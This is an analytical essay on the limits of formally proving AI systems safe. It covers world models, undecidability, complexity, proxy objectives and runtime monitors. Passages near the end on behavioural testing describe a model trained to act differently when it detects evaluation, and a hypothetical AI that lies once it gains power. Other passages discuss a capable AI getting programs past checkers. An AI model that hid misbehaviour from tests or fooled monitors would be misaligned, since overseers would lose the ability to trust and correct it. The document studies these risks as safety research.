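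A verifier can also check a robot's design against the rules. In one design, the robot finished its current task before responding to an emergency. The verifier produced a sequence of events in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the person fell, and took five minutes to call for help when the rules allowed only four.

These proofs concern events the robot can detect. Calinescu and colleagues use the person's agreement as a proxy for the person's autonomy, and the robot detects agreement through speech recognition. A confused or frightened "yes" counts as much as a considered one, so the rule does not settle what real consent requires.

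The tool also checks only for bad outcomes that somebody has listed. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable situation, and acknowledge that it is hard to know when a set of rules is sufficient. The tool can't determine which side of a conflict should give way. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one rule that requires a system to notify a caregiver and another that blocks the message. Resolving this conflict means choosing between preventing harm and respecting the user's privacy and autonomy. If the people writing the rules can't agree, the method may end with the developer abandoning the system, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

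### Predicting how lives turn out

RSS and SLEEC rules limit what a system does, but people often care more about the results. Suppose a city wants proof that an AI system advising poor families will not make them more likely to lose their homes. The proof would need a world model that predicts what happens to families over several years.

The best-known test of such predictions is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. It used data from a study in which researchers interviewed more than 4,200 American families at the birth of a child, around 2000, and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Participants received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family up to age 9 and, for half of the families, six outcomes at age 15. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (2018) lists the outcomes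 as the child's grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or had job training.

The organisers scored each model by

R² = 1 − (sum of its squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

According to *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), 160 teams built models to predict six life outcomes, and the best were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 10 per cent smaller than when guessing the average. The scores are not fully comparable because, as *The InterModel Vigorish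 (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out, the yes-or-no outcomes differed in how common they were. In the training data, about 21 per cent of caregivers had lost a job, while 6 per cent of families had been evicted.

To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had much better or worse grades than the best model predicted. They divide the error into two parts. If X is everything the data contain about a child, Y is the child's grade average and f(X) is the prediction, then

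E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first part, irreducible error, exists because children who look identical in the data get different grades. One boy, Charles, attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. In the term whose grades the model was predicting, he worked in the basement and played video games. The model predicted an average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he got 1.75. A girl called Hennessey said in the survey at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

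The second part, learning error, is the gap between the prediction and the true average for children who look identical in the data. Even if every piece of information were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Collecting more information about each child reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because it creates more combinations to learn about.

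Most other outcomes are also hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But the median improvement over a model that used one piece of information was only 0.01.

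Better AI might improve on these results. Cantrell and colleagues used a small sample and did not test the newest methods. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists small samples as one possible explanation for the Challenge's results, along with unpredictable outcomes and incomplete theories of child development. However, a better learning method reduces only the learning error. To reduce the rest, a system would need more information, such as daily conversations with Charles that revealed he had moved to the basement. It might then predict next week's homework quite well. But Bella, another child in the study, began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly, and no information collected when she was 9 would have included his death.

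A specification could limit the average eviction rate, so the city wouldn't necessarily need a prediction for each family. Averages for large groups are much easier to estimate. But an average measured before the system is in use may no longer be accurate once families start to act on its advice.

### Predictions that people react to

Suppose a traffic app predicts that 80 per cent of drivers will use a bridge tomorrow. Many drivers see the prediction and choose another route, so the bridge is half empty. A prediction can also cause the event it predicts, as when customers hear that their bank will fail and make it fail by withdrawing their money.

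In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that if a forecaster could make a correct prediction in private, then under fairly general conditions a correct public prediction also exists. This answers the worry that no accurate model of society could be public because every published prediction would change people's behaviour and so make itself false.

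Let p be the published share of drivers who will use the bridge, and R(p) the share who use it after seeing p. The prediction is correct if R(p) = p. Neither share can be below 0 or above 1, so R(p) − p is zero or more when p is 0, and zero or less when p is 1. If R changes continuously, R(p) − p must be zero somewhere in between. For example, if

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p

then a prediction of 80 per cent brings only 32 per cent of drivers to the bridge, but a prediction of 50 per cent brings exactly 50 per cent.

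The argument needs R to be continuous. Suppose every driver used the bridge when the prediction was below 50 per cent and avoided it otherwise. Any prediction below 50 per cent would then bring everybody and any other would bring nobody, so no public prediction could be correct. Real drivers differ, so their combined reaction is probably smoother. The more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes a forecaster who can already predict people's behaviour in private and knows how they would react to a public prediction. The Fragile Families Challenge suggests that forecasters often cannot make even the private prediction.

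A forecaster who does not know R can sometimes find the right prediction by trial and error. If the app starts at 80 per cent and each day predicts whatever happened the day before, its predictions go 80, 32, 61, 44, 54 and so on, approaching 50. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and three colleagues generalised this to machine-learning models. They call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that people produce in response to it. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough and the model's errors are measured by a well-behaved formula. In the bridge example, the predictions settle because a change in the prediction changes the number of drivers by only 0.6 times as much.

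A stable prediction can still be harmful. If customers stay calm when a bank's failure seems unlikely and rush to withdraw when it seems likely, either "the bank will survive" or "the bank will fail" can be correct once somebody publishes it. A specification that requires only accuracy would allow either prediction.

People's reactions to an AI system also make it difficult to validate a world model before deployment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a traffic simulator might predict accidents accurately for one version of a self-driving car and be wrong about the next. The new version might make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, and the simulator would have no data on their response. This is one reason RSS assumes limits on other drivers' behaviour instead of predicting it.

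### Preferences that the system changes

An AI system can also change the preferences by which people judge it. Micah Carroll and four colleagues modeled this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) by replacing the fixed reward function with one that can change over time, partly in response to what the system does.

Suppose a video app can show a woman one of three kinds of video for a year. She rates each option from 0 to 10, first according to her present preferences and then according to those she would have at the end of that year:

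| Videos | Rating by her present preferences | Rating by her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture she already likes | 5 | 5 |
| Angry political videos | 2 | 9 |
| Violin lessons | 2 | 9 |

If the specification requires the user's rating at the end of the year to be as high as possible, the app may turn her into someone who loves angry videos. If it requires the highest rating by her present preferences, the app will never show her the violin lessons, although she would be glad of them later. The specification could instead require both ratings to be at least as high as the mixture's, but this also rules out the lessons. Since the lessons and the angry videos have the same ratings, no rule based on these numbers alone can allow one and forbid the other.

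Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change. They found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious, and concluded that there may be no straightforward solution. A developer could add a rule about how the app may influence people, such as a ban on deception. That would help, but distinguishing education from manipulation would again require a model of why the woman's preferences changed.

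*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) calls this problem "performative target shift" and applies it to whole societies. If millions of people use AI systems every day, they may gradually become more willing to let AI make decisions for them. A later survey might find that the systems respect public values, partly because the systems have changed those values. A proof could use the values people held on a fixed date, but it would not show that people were right to hold those values or wrong to change them.

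### Systems that are harmless one at a time

Großmann's November 2026 paper also argues that individually aligned AI systems can form a harmful group. He describes studies in which language-model agents behaved worse together. In one, organisations of agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics, although the underlying models had been trained to follow the same ethical principles. In another, pressure to conform drove groups of agents towards the opposite of each agent's default position. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so they support his conclusion but don't prove it.

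Suppose a planning office can read 200 objections a month. Few people used to object, because writing an objection took a whole evening. Now 2,000 residents each ask an AI assistant to write an objection to a new road. Every assistant follows its user's instructions, tells the truth and breaks no law, but the office needs ten months to read the objections that arrive in one month. Großmann warns of this kind of overload, because many institutions rely on the effort of using them to limit demand.

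A proof about each assistant would not reveal the problem if the specification covered only that assistant's behaviour. The developer could write a specification for the whole group, but Großmann argues that the same problem would then arise when the group interacts with other groups and institutions. He concludes that alignment has to be established again at every level.

Some proofs about groups are still possible. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users follow the rules and assumptions of RSS, there will be no accidents. The proof extends from one car to all of them because a collision happens between particular cars, and each car can keep its own safe distance. By contrast, the backlog at the planning office is a total that no single assistant can see or control.

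The office could turn the total into individual limits by accepting only 200 objections a month and giving out numbered permits. A verifier could then check that no assistant files an objection without a permit. Someone would still have to decide which residents get the permits, and Arrow's theorem limits how far any method of combining their preferences can settle that question. Drawing lots would be fair to the residents, but it might leave out the only resident who had noticed that the road would flood.

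## Whether the proof itself can be computed

Even with a perfect world model and an agreed specification, somebody has to find the proof. No procedure can do this for every possible program, but engineers can do it for many particular programs, although it may take enormous resources.

### Rice's theorem

A rule that a hospital's program must never send a patient's records to her employer is easy to formalise. If sending the records is a single instruction, SEND, then what counts as a violation doesn't depend on human judgement. The question of whether a program ever performs SEND is decidable if some procedure, given any program, always stops with the right answer.

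Call this imagined procedure V. Now take any program M, for instance one that searches for the solution to a puzzle and stops only if it finds one. Write a new program Q with two steps:

1. Run M in isolation, so that it cannot send anything.
2. If M stops, perform SEND.

Q breaks the rule exactly when M stops, so V could determine whether any given program stops. V therefore cannot exist, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. A program could run any such procedure on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

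In 1953 Henry Rice published a general version of this result. A property is undecidable if it depends only on what programs do and some programs have it while others lack it. The proof is nearly the same. It takes a program that runs forever and does nothing visible, and a second program, R, that differs from it in the property. It then constructs a program, Q, that runs M in isolation and then behaves like R. Q behaves like R if M stops and like the silent program if it does not, so anyone who could decide the property could decide whether M stops.

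Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. Checking whether the text contains the SEND instruction is easy, and a program without it is safe.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of a short, readable program that is hard to prove safe. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. There are no counterexamples below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no test that anyone has time to run will settle whether the program is safe.

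### What finite evidence can confirm

Anyone can confirm that a program breaks the hospital's rule by running it until it sends the records, but running it cannot confirm that it complies, because it might send them at the next step. Reading the code often helps, but Pérez-Acle proves that no single form of checkable evidence exists for every safe program. If one did, a computer could run the program and search for the evidence at the same time. Eventually either the program would send the records or the search would find the evidence, so the question would be decidable after all.

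Other requirements are worse:

| Requirement | Can finite evidence confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A program that has left a request unanswered for a year may still answer it tomorrow, and one that has answered every request so far may never answer the next. When checking whether a program leaks secrets, two reports that agree so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, the program may just be slow to finish it.

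None of these requirements involves human values. They would be just as hard to verify for a program nobody used, so a complete formal model of humans would not make verifying them easier.

Every checker that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program of about the checker's own length. This program searches for the checker's approval of itself and breaks the safety rule if it finds that approval. Approving the program would therefore be a mistake, so the checker never approves it and the program never breaks the rule. As in the theorem of Panigrahy and Sharan, a person who trusts the checker can see that the program is safe, although the checker can never certify it.

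Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with up to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one, except possibly among the few whose status remained unknown. This is reassuring about accidents, but less so about a capable AI system trying to get a program past the checker, since it would not write programs at random.

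### Claims about advanced AI

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to an AI system far more intelligent than any human. They consider the system contained if a control procedure stops it whenever it would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Their proof is the reduction above, with "harm humans" in place of SEND. They acknowledge that verification works for restricted kinds of program, but argue that a superintelligence could not be restricted this way because it would be able to run any program and its input would be the state of the whole world.

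The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that sorts all programs perfectly. It may still be possible to verify a particular system, even one that can run any program. One example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Tegmark and Omohundro cite as a formally verified system that took a "gargantuan effort". The proof also defines containment more strictly than safety requires, because a control procedure that sometimes blocked harmless actions would not qualify.

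*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ(x) be the program that program x turns itself into. The theorem is that no algorithm can determine, for every x, whether x keeps its safety status when it becomes Φ(x). The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status, and assumes that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe.

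A system whose behaviour keeps changing can still have a lasting guarantee, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes otherwise. In the insulin system GlucOS, a simple verified function limits how far the neural network can raise the dose. The network could change every day without exceeding that limit, so the assumption about Φ is false for this property. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting Φ avoids the theorem, but regards it as a sacrifice of generality. For an insulin pump, that sacrifice seems very small.

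### What Gödel's theorem adds

Gumbau Mezquita also relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Some truths cannot be proved from the verifier's axioms, so an AI system could be safe even if those axioms cannot be used to prove it.

The existence of unprovable truths mostly restates Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops. If some set of reliable axioms could prove that a program runs forever whenever it does, a computer could search for that proof while running the program, and would always find out whether the program stops. Because that is impossible, some program runs forever without any proof of this from those axioms. Stronger axioms may supply the missing proof, and there is no particular reason to expect the safety of a real system to be unprovable.

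Because of incompleteness, a program with unlimited memory may be safe even if no proof of its safety exists. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that a safety property with no proof must be possible to violate is therefore wrong for such programs. They point out that real computers have only finitely many states. Their argument does hold for a fully described finite machine, since checking every state would amount to a proof, but that proof could be too long for anyone to write down.

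*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes the broader claim that the theorems of Gödel and Turing imply that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. But a program can be unpredictable in most respects and still have a property that is easy to prove. For example, nobody can predict the moves of the best chess programs without running them, but a few lines of code can ensure that every move is legal.

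### Systems designed for proof

Omohundro responded to Rice's theorem by arguing that engineers can choose designs for which proofs are feasible. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. A designer starts with components that provably have the desired property and joins them only in ways that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property. Linux uses a related approach for small programs that extend its core. Its verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones.

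Melo and colleagues also want AI systems that always stop. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always stops because it consists of a fixed number of calculations. An agent that calls the network repeatedly may not stop, but its developer can add a counter that ends the loop. If the input has L bits, a tester could then in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. A message of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible inputs, so Melo and colleagues rightly call the problem "decidable, though intractable".

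One proposed method requires much less work and applies to any system that always stops. Let J(i, o) be 1 if output o is acceptable for input i, and 0 otherwise. The network computes o, and a filter releases it only if J(i, o) = 1. Otherwise the filter releases a default output that satisfies J. A two-line proof shows that the final output always satisfies J, whatever the network does.

This works very well if somebody can write J. For the man who asked about paracetamol, J would have to determine whether a reply will harm him, which is the problem the earlier models of minds and values failed to solve. The filter also needs an acceptable default for every input. "Ask a pharmacist" is a reasonable default for a man with a headache, but not for one who has just taken an overdose.

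Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A logical sentence can describe a run of a program M from its start until it stops, and some finite structure fits this sentence exactly when M stops. No procedure can determine for every program whether it stops, so none can determine for every sentence whether any finite structure fits it. A verifier can still check one finite machine exhaustively, but no general procedure can check a property across all finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a general AI system needs this wider guarantee because it might turn itself into any of these machines.

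That reply does not defeat the proposal. If the designer fixes the amount of memory, the system has only finitely many possible configurations. Some designs also have a proof that covers every size. For example, a short proof by induction shows that the school method of adding numbers column by column works however long the numbers are. Gumbau Mezquita's objection about cost is harder to answer.

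### Decidable but too expensive

A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. Watching it for that long would show whether it ever breaks a rule, but even for 1,000 bits this could take about 10³⁰¹ steps.

No infallible checker can verify every program much faster than running it. Suppose a program must not perform SEND within T steps. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early enough, the program still has time to do the opposite within the T steps. An infallible checker must therefore spend roughly T steps on this program.

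Computer scientists classify such problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, so it is as hard as any of them. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verifying an AI system's safety is coNP-complete, and Großmann collects several other results.

| Question | Complete for | What the class contains |
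|---|---|---|
| Does some input make a simple kind of neural network break a given rule? | NP | Problems where a "yes" has short evidence that is quick to check |
| Is a system safe for every input? | coNP | Problems where a "no" has such evidence |
| Does a finite-state design meet requirements about the order of events? | PSPACE | Problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes |
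| Does an idealised transformer, the type of network behind language models, have a simple property? | EXPSPACE | Problems solvable with memory that may grow exponentially |

The first two rows show the earlier asymmetry in the finite case. A single harmful input proves that a system is unsafe, but proving it safe may take an enormous number of steps.

All of these worst-case results mean that some systems are very hard to verify. For the first three rows, this conclusion assumes that the complexity classes contain problems with no fast solution, as most researchers believe. A given system may be easier to verify, as Großmann acknowledges. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is also NP-complete, yet Tegmark and Omohundro note that by 2000 engineers routinely used programs that solve this problem to check chip designs. Real chips have a regular structure that makes the formulas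 easier than the worst case.

Large neural networks have much less structure that helps with a proof. In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues verified properties of experimental 300-neuron networks for preventing aircraft collisions. By 2026, verifiers such as α,β-CROWN could handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. But they typically prove modest properties, such as that slight changes to one picture's pixels will not change the label the classifier gives it. Leading language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and the properties people care about concern whole conversations.

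The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables n. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). Estimates of how much computation verification requires are therefore no longer supported if they relied on the hypothesis. The completeness results still hold because they depend on translations between problems, and whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions remains open.

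The difference matters because some running times fall between fast and exponential. A method that took 2^√n steps on a problem with n variables would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables, which is still too slow but far fewer than the 10³⁰¹⁰ needed by a method that took 2ⁿ steps. Gumbau Mezquita overlooks these intermediate times in claiming that some specifications need exponential time if PSPACE contains problems with no fast solution. That assumption rules out only methods whose running time grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

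### What AI theorem provers change

Tegmark and Omohundro treat proof as a search problem. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking a candidate is easy. A complete proof checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes 300 lines of code. Dividing a proof into parts makes the search much easier. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates for the whole proof but 2⁵⁰ for each half, searching for the halves separately reduces the number of candidates by a factor of about 560 trillion.

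In 2023, the best available result was an AI system that proved 82.6 per cent of a collection of known Metamath theorems. Three years later, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and supplied a proof that a computer could check. Finding a proof for a well-designed program is now a much smaller obstacle.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI system able to check everything another general system might do must itself be general, and so needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. Requiring the first system to supply a proof helps with this problem, because its supervisor can then be a simple proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

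Rice's theorem still applies to better provers, since a prover is itself a program and will fail to verify some safe programs. Huge neural networks also remain hard to reason about, even with better provers. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would extract what a network has learnt and rewrite it as ordinary code that is easier to verify, but nobody has done this for a whole large language model.

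Once a checker has accepted a proof, the remaining risk lies mostly in the specification and the world model, with a little in the checker and its hardware. In Smith's example, an AI system asked for a factoring program that meets the specification A × B = C could write one that always answers 1 and C, and prove it correct. The answer is useless, but a system that searches for the easiest program to prove will probably find it first. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to remain in charge of the specification, with help from AI. As proofs become easier to produce, the guarantee depends more on those humans noticing what they have left out of the specification.

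### Testing instead of proving

If a proof would take too much computation, developers can test the system instead. Suppose a tester samples 3,000 conversations at random from those a chatbot will have in use, and finds no harmful reply. If one reply in 1,000 were harmful, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower, as long as the chatbot behaves the same way in tests as in use.

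*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines cases where tests cannot reveal what governs a system's behaviour. If two hypotheses give the same probability to every possible set of test results, the tests cannot distinguish them. For example, one hypothesis might be that the system always follows the rules, and the other that it follows them only when it detects a test.

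The result requires that the tests be finite and record only behaviour, and that the system be able to detect some sign of a test and act on it. Santos-Grueiro counts any correlation between the sign and the test as awareness, but a weak correlation would not hide much misbehaviour. If the system mistook one test in 100 for real use and misbehaved each time, 1,000 tests would catch it about ten times. To avoid discovery altogether, it would have to misbehave only when it saw a sign that never appears in tests.

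Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave differently when it was being evaluated. It complied perfectly when the prompt said it was being evaluated, but not when the prompt only implied this. The experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but doesn't show that it is common. The behaviour may also arise unintentionally. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

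The philosopher Marcus Arvan is more pessimistic in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American. He compares an AI system that tells the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power at a certain moment and then lies. All the evidence before that moment fits both systems, so Arvan concludes that safety testing can at best create an illusion of safety. But the evidence that a bridge is sound also fits a bridge that will later collapse for no reason, and engineers are right to ignore that possibility. AI systems deserve more suspicion than bridges mainly because they might recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

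Santos-Grueiro more reasonably concludes that tests can find failures and narrow down what a system is likely to do under similar conditions, while stronger claims need evidence from inside the system. A formal proof would provide such evidence, because a verifier examines the program itself and could in principle distinguish Arvan's truthful system from the one that will later lie. If a system is too large to verify, testers can at least remove signs that it is being tested, for instance by replaying real conversations. This is harder if the system would misbehave only once it controlled a power grid. Testers would then have to build a simulation that the system could not distinguish from the real grid, or give it control of the real one.

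## What a proof guarantees when the model of humans is incomplete

Suppose a care home uses an AI system to plan its staff's time, and somebody proves that the plans meet a specification. Even if the proof is correct, the residents may still suffer. The world model may be wrong about what people do, for instance if a man hides his tablets instead of swallowing them. Or the specification may leave out something the residents value, such as having somebody to talk to.

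### Errors in the world model

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues applies to errors like the hidden tablets. Here ε is the maximum chance of an error at each of n steps. With an ε of 0.001, the bound guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding harm over 1,000 steps. The true chance may be much higher, because many errors do no harm, as would be the case if the man had hidden a vitamin pill.

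The formula multiplies the probabilities of getting through each step without an error, so ε must limit the probability of an error at each step given that there have been none so far. Limiting each step's error probability without that condition is not enough. Suppose every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error, equally likely to fall at any step. Each step then has an error probability of 0.001, but no run is free of errors, so the guarantee fails.

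An engineer could estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. After N steps without an error, she can be 95 per cent confident that ε is below about 3/N. A 99 per cent guarantee over 1,000 steps needs an ε of about 0.00001, so she would have to observe about 300,000 error-free steps. An insulin pump that takes a reading every five minutes would need just under three years to record that many, and a hundred pumps would need about ten days. But a chatbot's developer rarely learns whether a reader misunderstood a reply, and so can't count the errors.

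Even a carefully measured error rate can mislead if the AI system uses the model to choose its plans. Suppose the care home has 1,000 possible plans, each worth 50 points to the residents. The model scores 999 of them correctly and mistakenly gives the last one 80. Its error rate is one in a thousand, but a system that picks the highest-scoring plan will always pick the one the model scored incorrectly.

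Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system run only for a limited period before verifying it again. That raises the guarantee for each period, but at an ε of 0.001 the guarantee across ten consecutive periods of 100 steps is still 37 per cent, unless somebody finds and corrects the model's errors between periods.

### Goods missing from the specification

A world model can be right about every hour the staff work and still not help the lonely residents. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a person values several things but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. The person wants more of each thing, but resources are limited.

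Suppose the care home has nine staff hours a week for each resident, to divide among nursing, meals and conversation. The value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour adds more than the fifth. The system's objective, the proxy, counts only nursing and meals.

| Plan | Nursing | Meals | Conversation | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
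| Best for the resident | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| Best by the proxy | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

As the system moves hours into nursing and meals, the resident's life improves at first and then gets worse than it was at the start. A manager who checked halfway would conclude that the specification was working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a recommendation system whose designers measured advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community well-being.

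If the specification requires the highest possible proxy value, proving that the system meets it also proves that nobody talks to the residents. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result that if the system settles on a final state, everything the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If any conversation remained, the system could raise the proxy by moving some of that time to nursing, so it would not yet have settled.

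The damage in this example is limited because the true value never falls below 4.24. It would be much worse if each good were worth the logarithm of its hours, which falls without limit as the hours approach zero. The best plan would then be worth 3.30, but the true value would drop to −1.60 if the system could cut conversation to 36 seconds a week, and to about −6.28 if it could cut conversation to a third of a second.

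Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, whichever goods the proxy leaves out, under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Mathematically, for any given value, the set of feasible states with at least that true value is compact.) Second, at least one neglected good can fall low enough to cause such a loss. A law that guarantees every resident an hour of company would keep the second condition from holding, but whoever wrote it would have to know that company mattered.

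In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider how much a designer would have to specify to make a highly capable system safe. The system has knowledge of its surroundings and a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, and it chooses the actions that score best on that objective. They compare it with a robot that acts at random, which would probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would do far more damage by rearranging the world to suit that objective. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two robots' outcomes.

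Under the conditions Marklund and colleagues assume, avoiding catastrophe would take an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. Supplying it through examples and feedback doesn't help, because they need at least as many bits as the finished objective contains about those preferences. The researchers conclude that the designer has to limit the system's capabilities, and prove that the right limit also leads to valuable results. In the care home, for example, a system that stopped at three hours of each good would have done very well.

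The assumption that nearly all outcomes have almost no value to people is plausible for a system able to rearrange the world, but less so for one that can only change a staff rota.

### Safer ways to write the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to optimize further. The care home could require at least three hours of nursing and three of meals. The system can then meet the specification in six hours and gains nothing by taking the remaining three hours from conversation.

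But the specification doesn't forbid the system from taking them. If the manager also asks the system to save money, it can send the staff home for those three hours, and the proof still holds. The resident's true value is then 3.46, even lower than under the system that maximised the proxy. This kind of specification avoids creating an incentive for such actions itself, but it doesn't stop other goals from creating one.

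Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system that leaves unchanged everything its objective doesn't mention. If conversation stays at its present level, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the system would need a list of what to leave alone, and a designer who could write that list could have put everything on it in the objective. Researchers have tried to avoid needing the list by penalising any large change to the world, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

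Another approach is to use a conservative condition, which is enough for safety but stricter than necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that a system have no incentive to influence the outside world. A milder condition for the care home would forbid the system from ever reducing the time a resident spends with another person, whatever they are doing together. This protects conversation without defining it, but it also stops the system from shortening a bath that the resident hates. I think this is the most useful of these remedies, but somebody still needs at least a vague idea of what might go missing.

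Sometimes the whole system is also easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anybody" is fairly easy to formalise. The proof then needs an assumption about how often the camera misses someone. In a care home, the parts are easier to specify than the whole. A rule that every shift has a nurse is easy to check, but nobody can formalise the overall aim that the residents live well.

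### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

The self-driving car could check its assumptions as it drove and switch to a backup system when they failed. If this monitor caught 99 per cent of the world model's errors before they did harm, the effective ε would fall from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the guarantee over 1,000 steps would rise from 37 per cent to 99 per cent. The higher guarantee holds only if somebody can establish that the monitor catches that share of errors.

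Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a design of this kind in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. An advanced controller runs the system most of the time, with a cautious one as backup. The verifier only has to prove that, for the next couple of steps, the advanced controller will keep the system in a region from which the cautious one could still recover, not that the advanced controller is always safe. If the system is about to leave that region, the cautious controller takes over.

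A monitor that hands control to a backup system suits machines that have a safe state to return to. A car can brake, and an insulin pump can stop before the dose gets too high. But if a chatbot has convinced a man that his headache is a tumour, it is far from clear what the backup system should do, or how the monitor would detect his fear.

Monitoring is also much better at detecting errors in the model than omissions from it. A blood test would reveal that a resident was not taking his tablets, because the result would differ from the model's prediction. But if the model predicts nothing about loneliness, observing a lonely resident cannot contradict it.

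### Incomplete contracts

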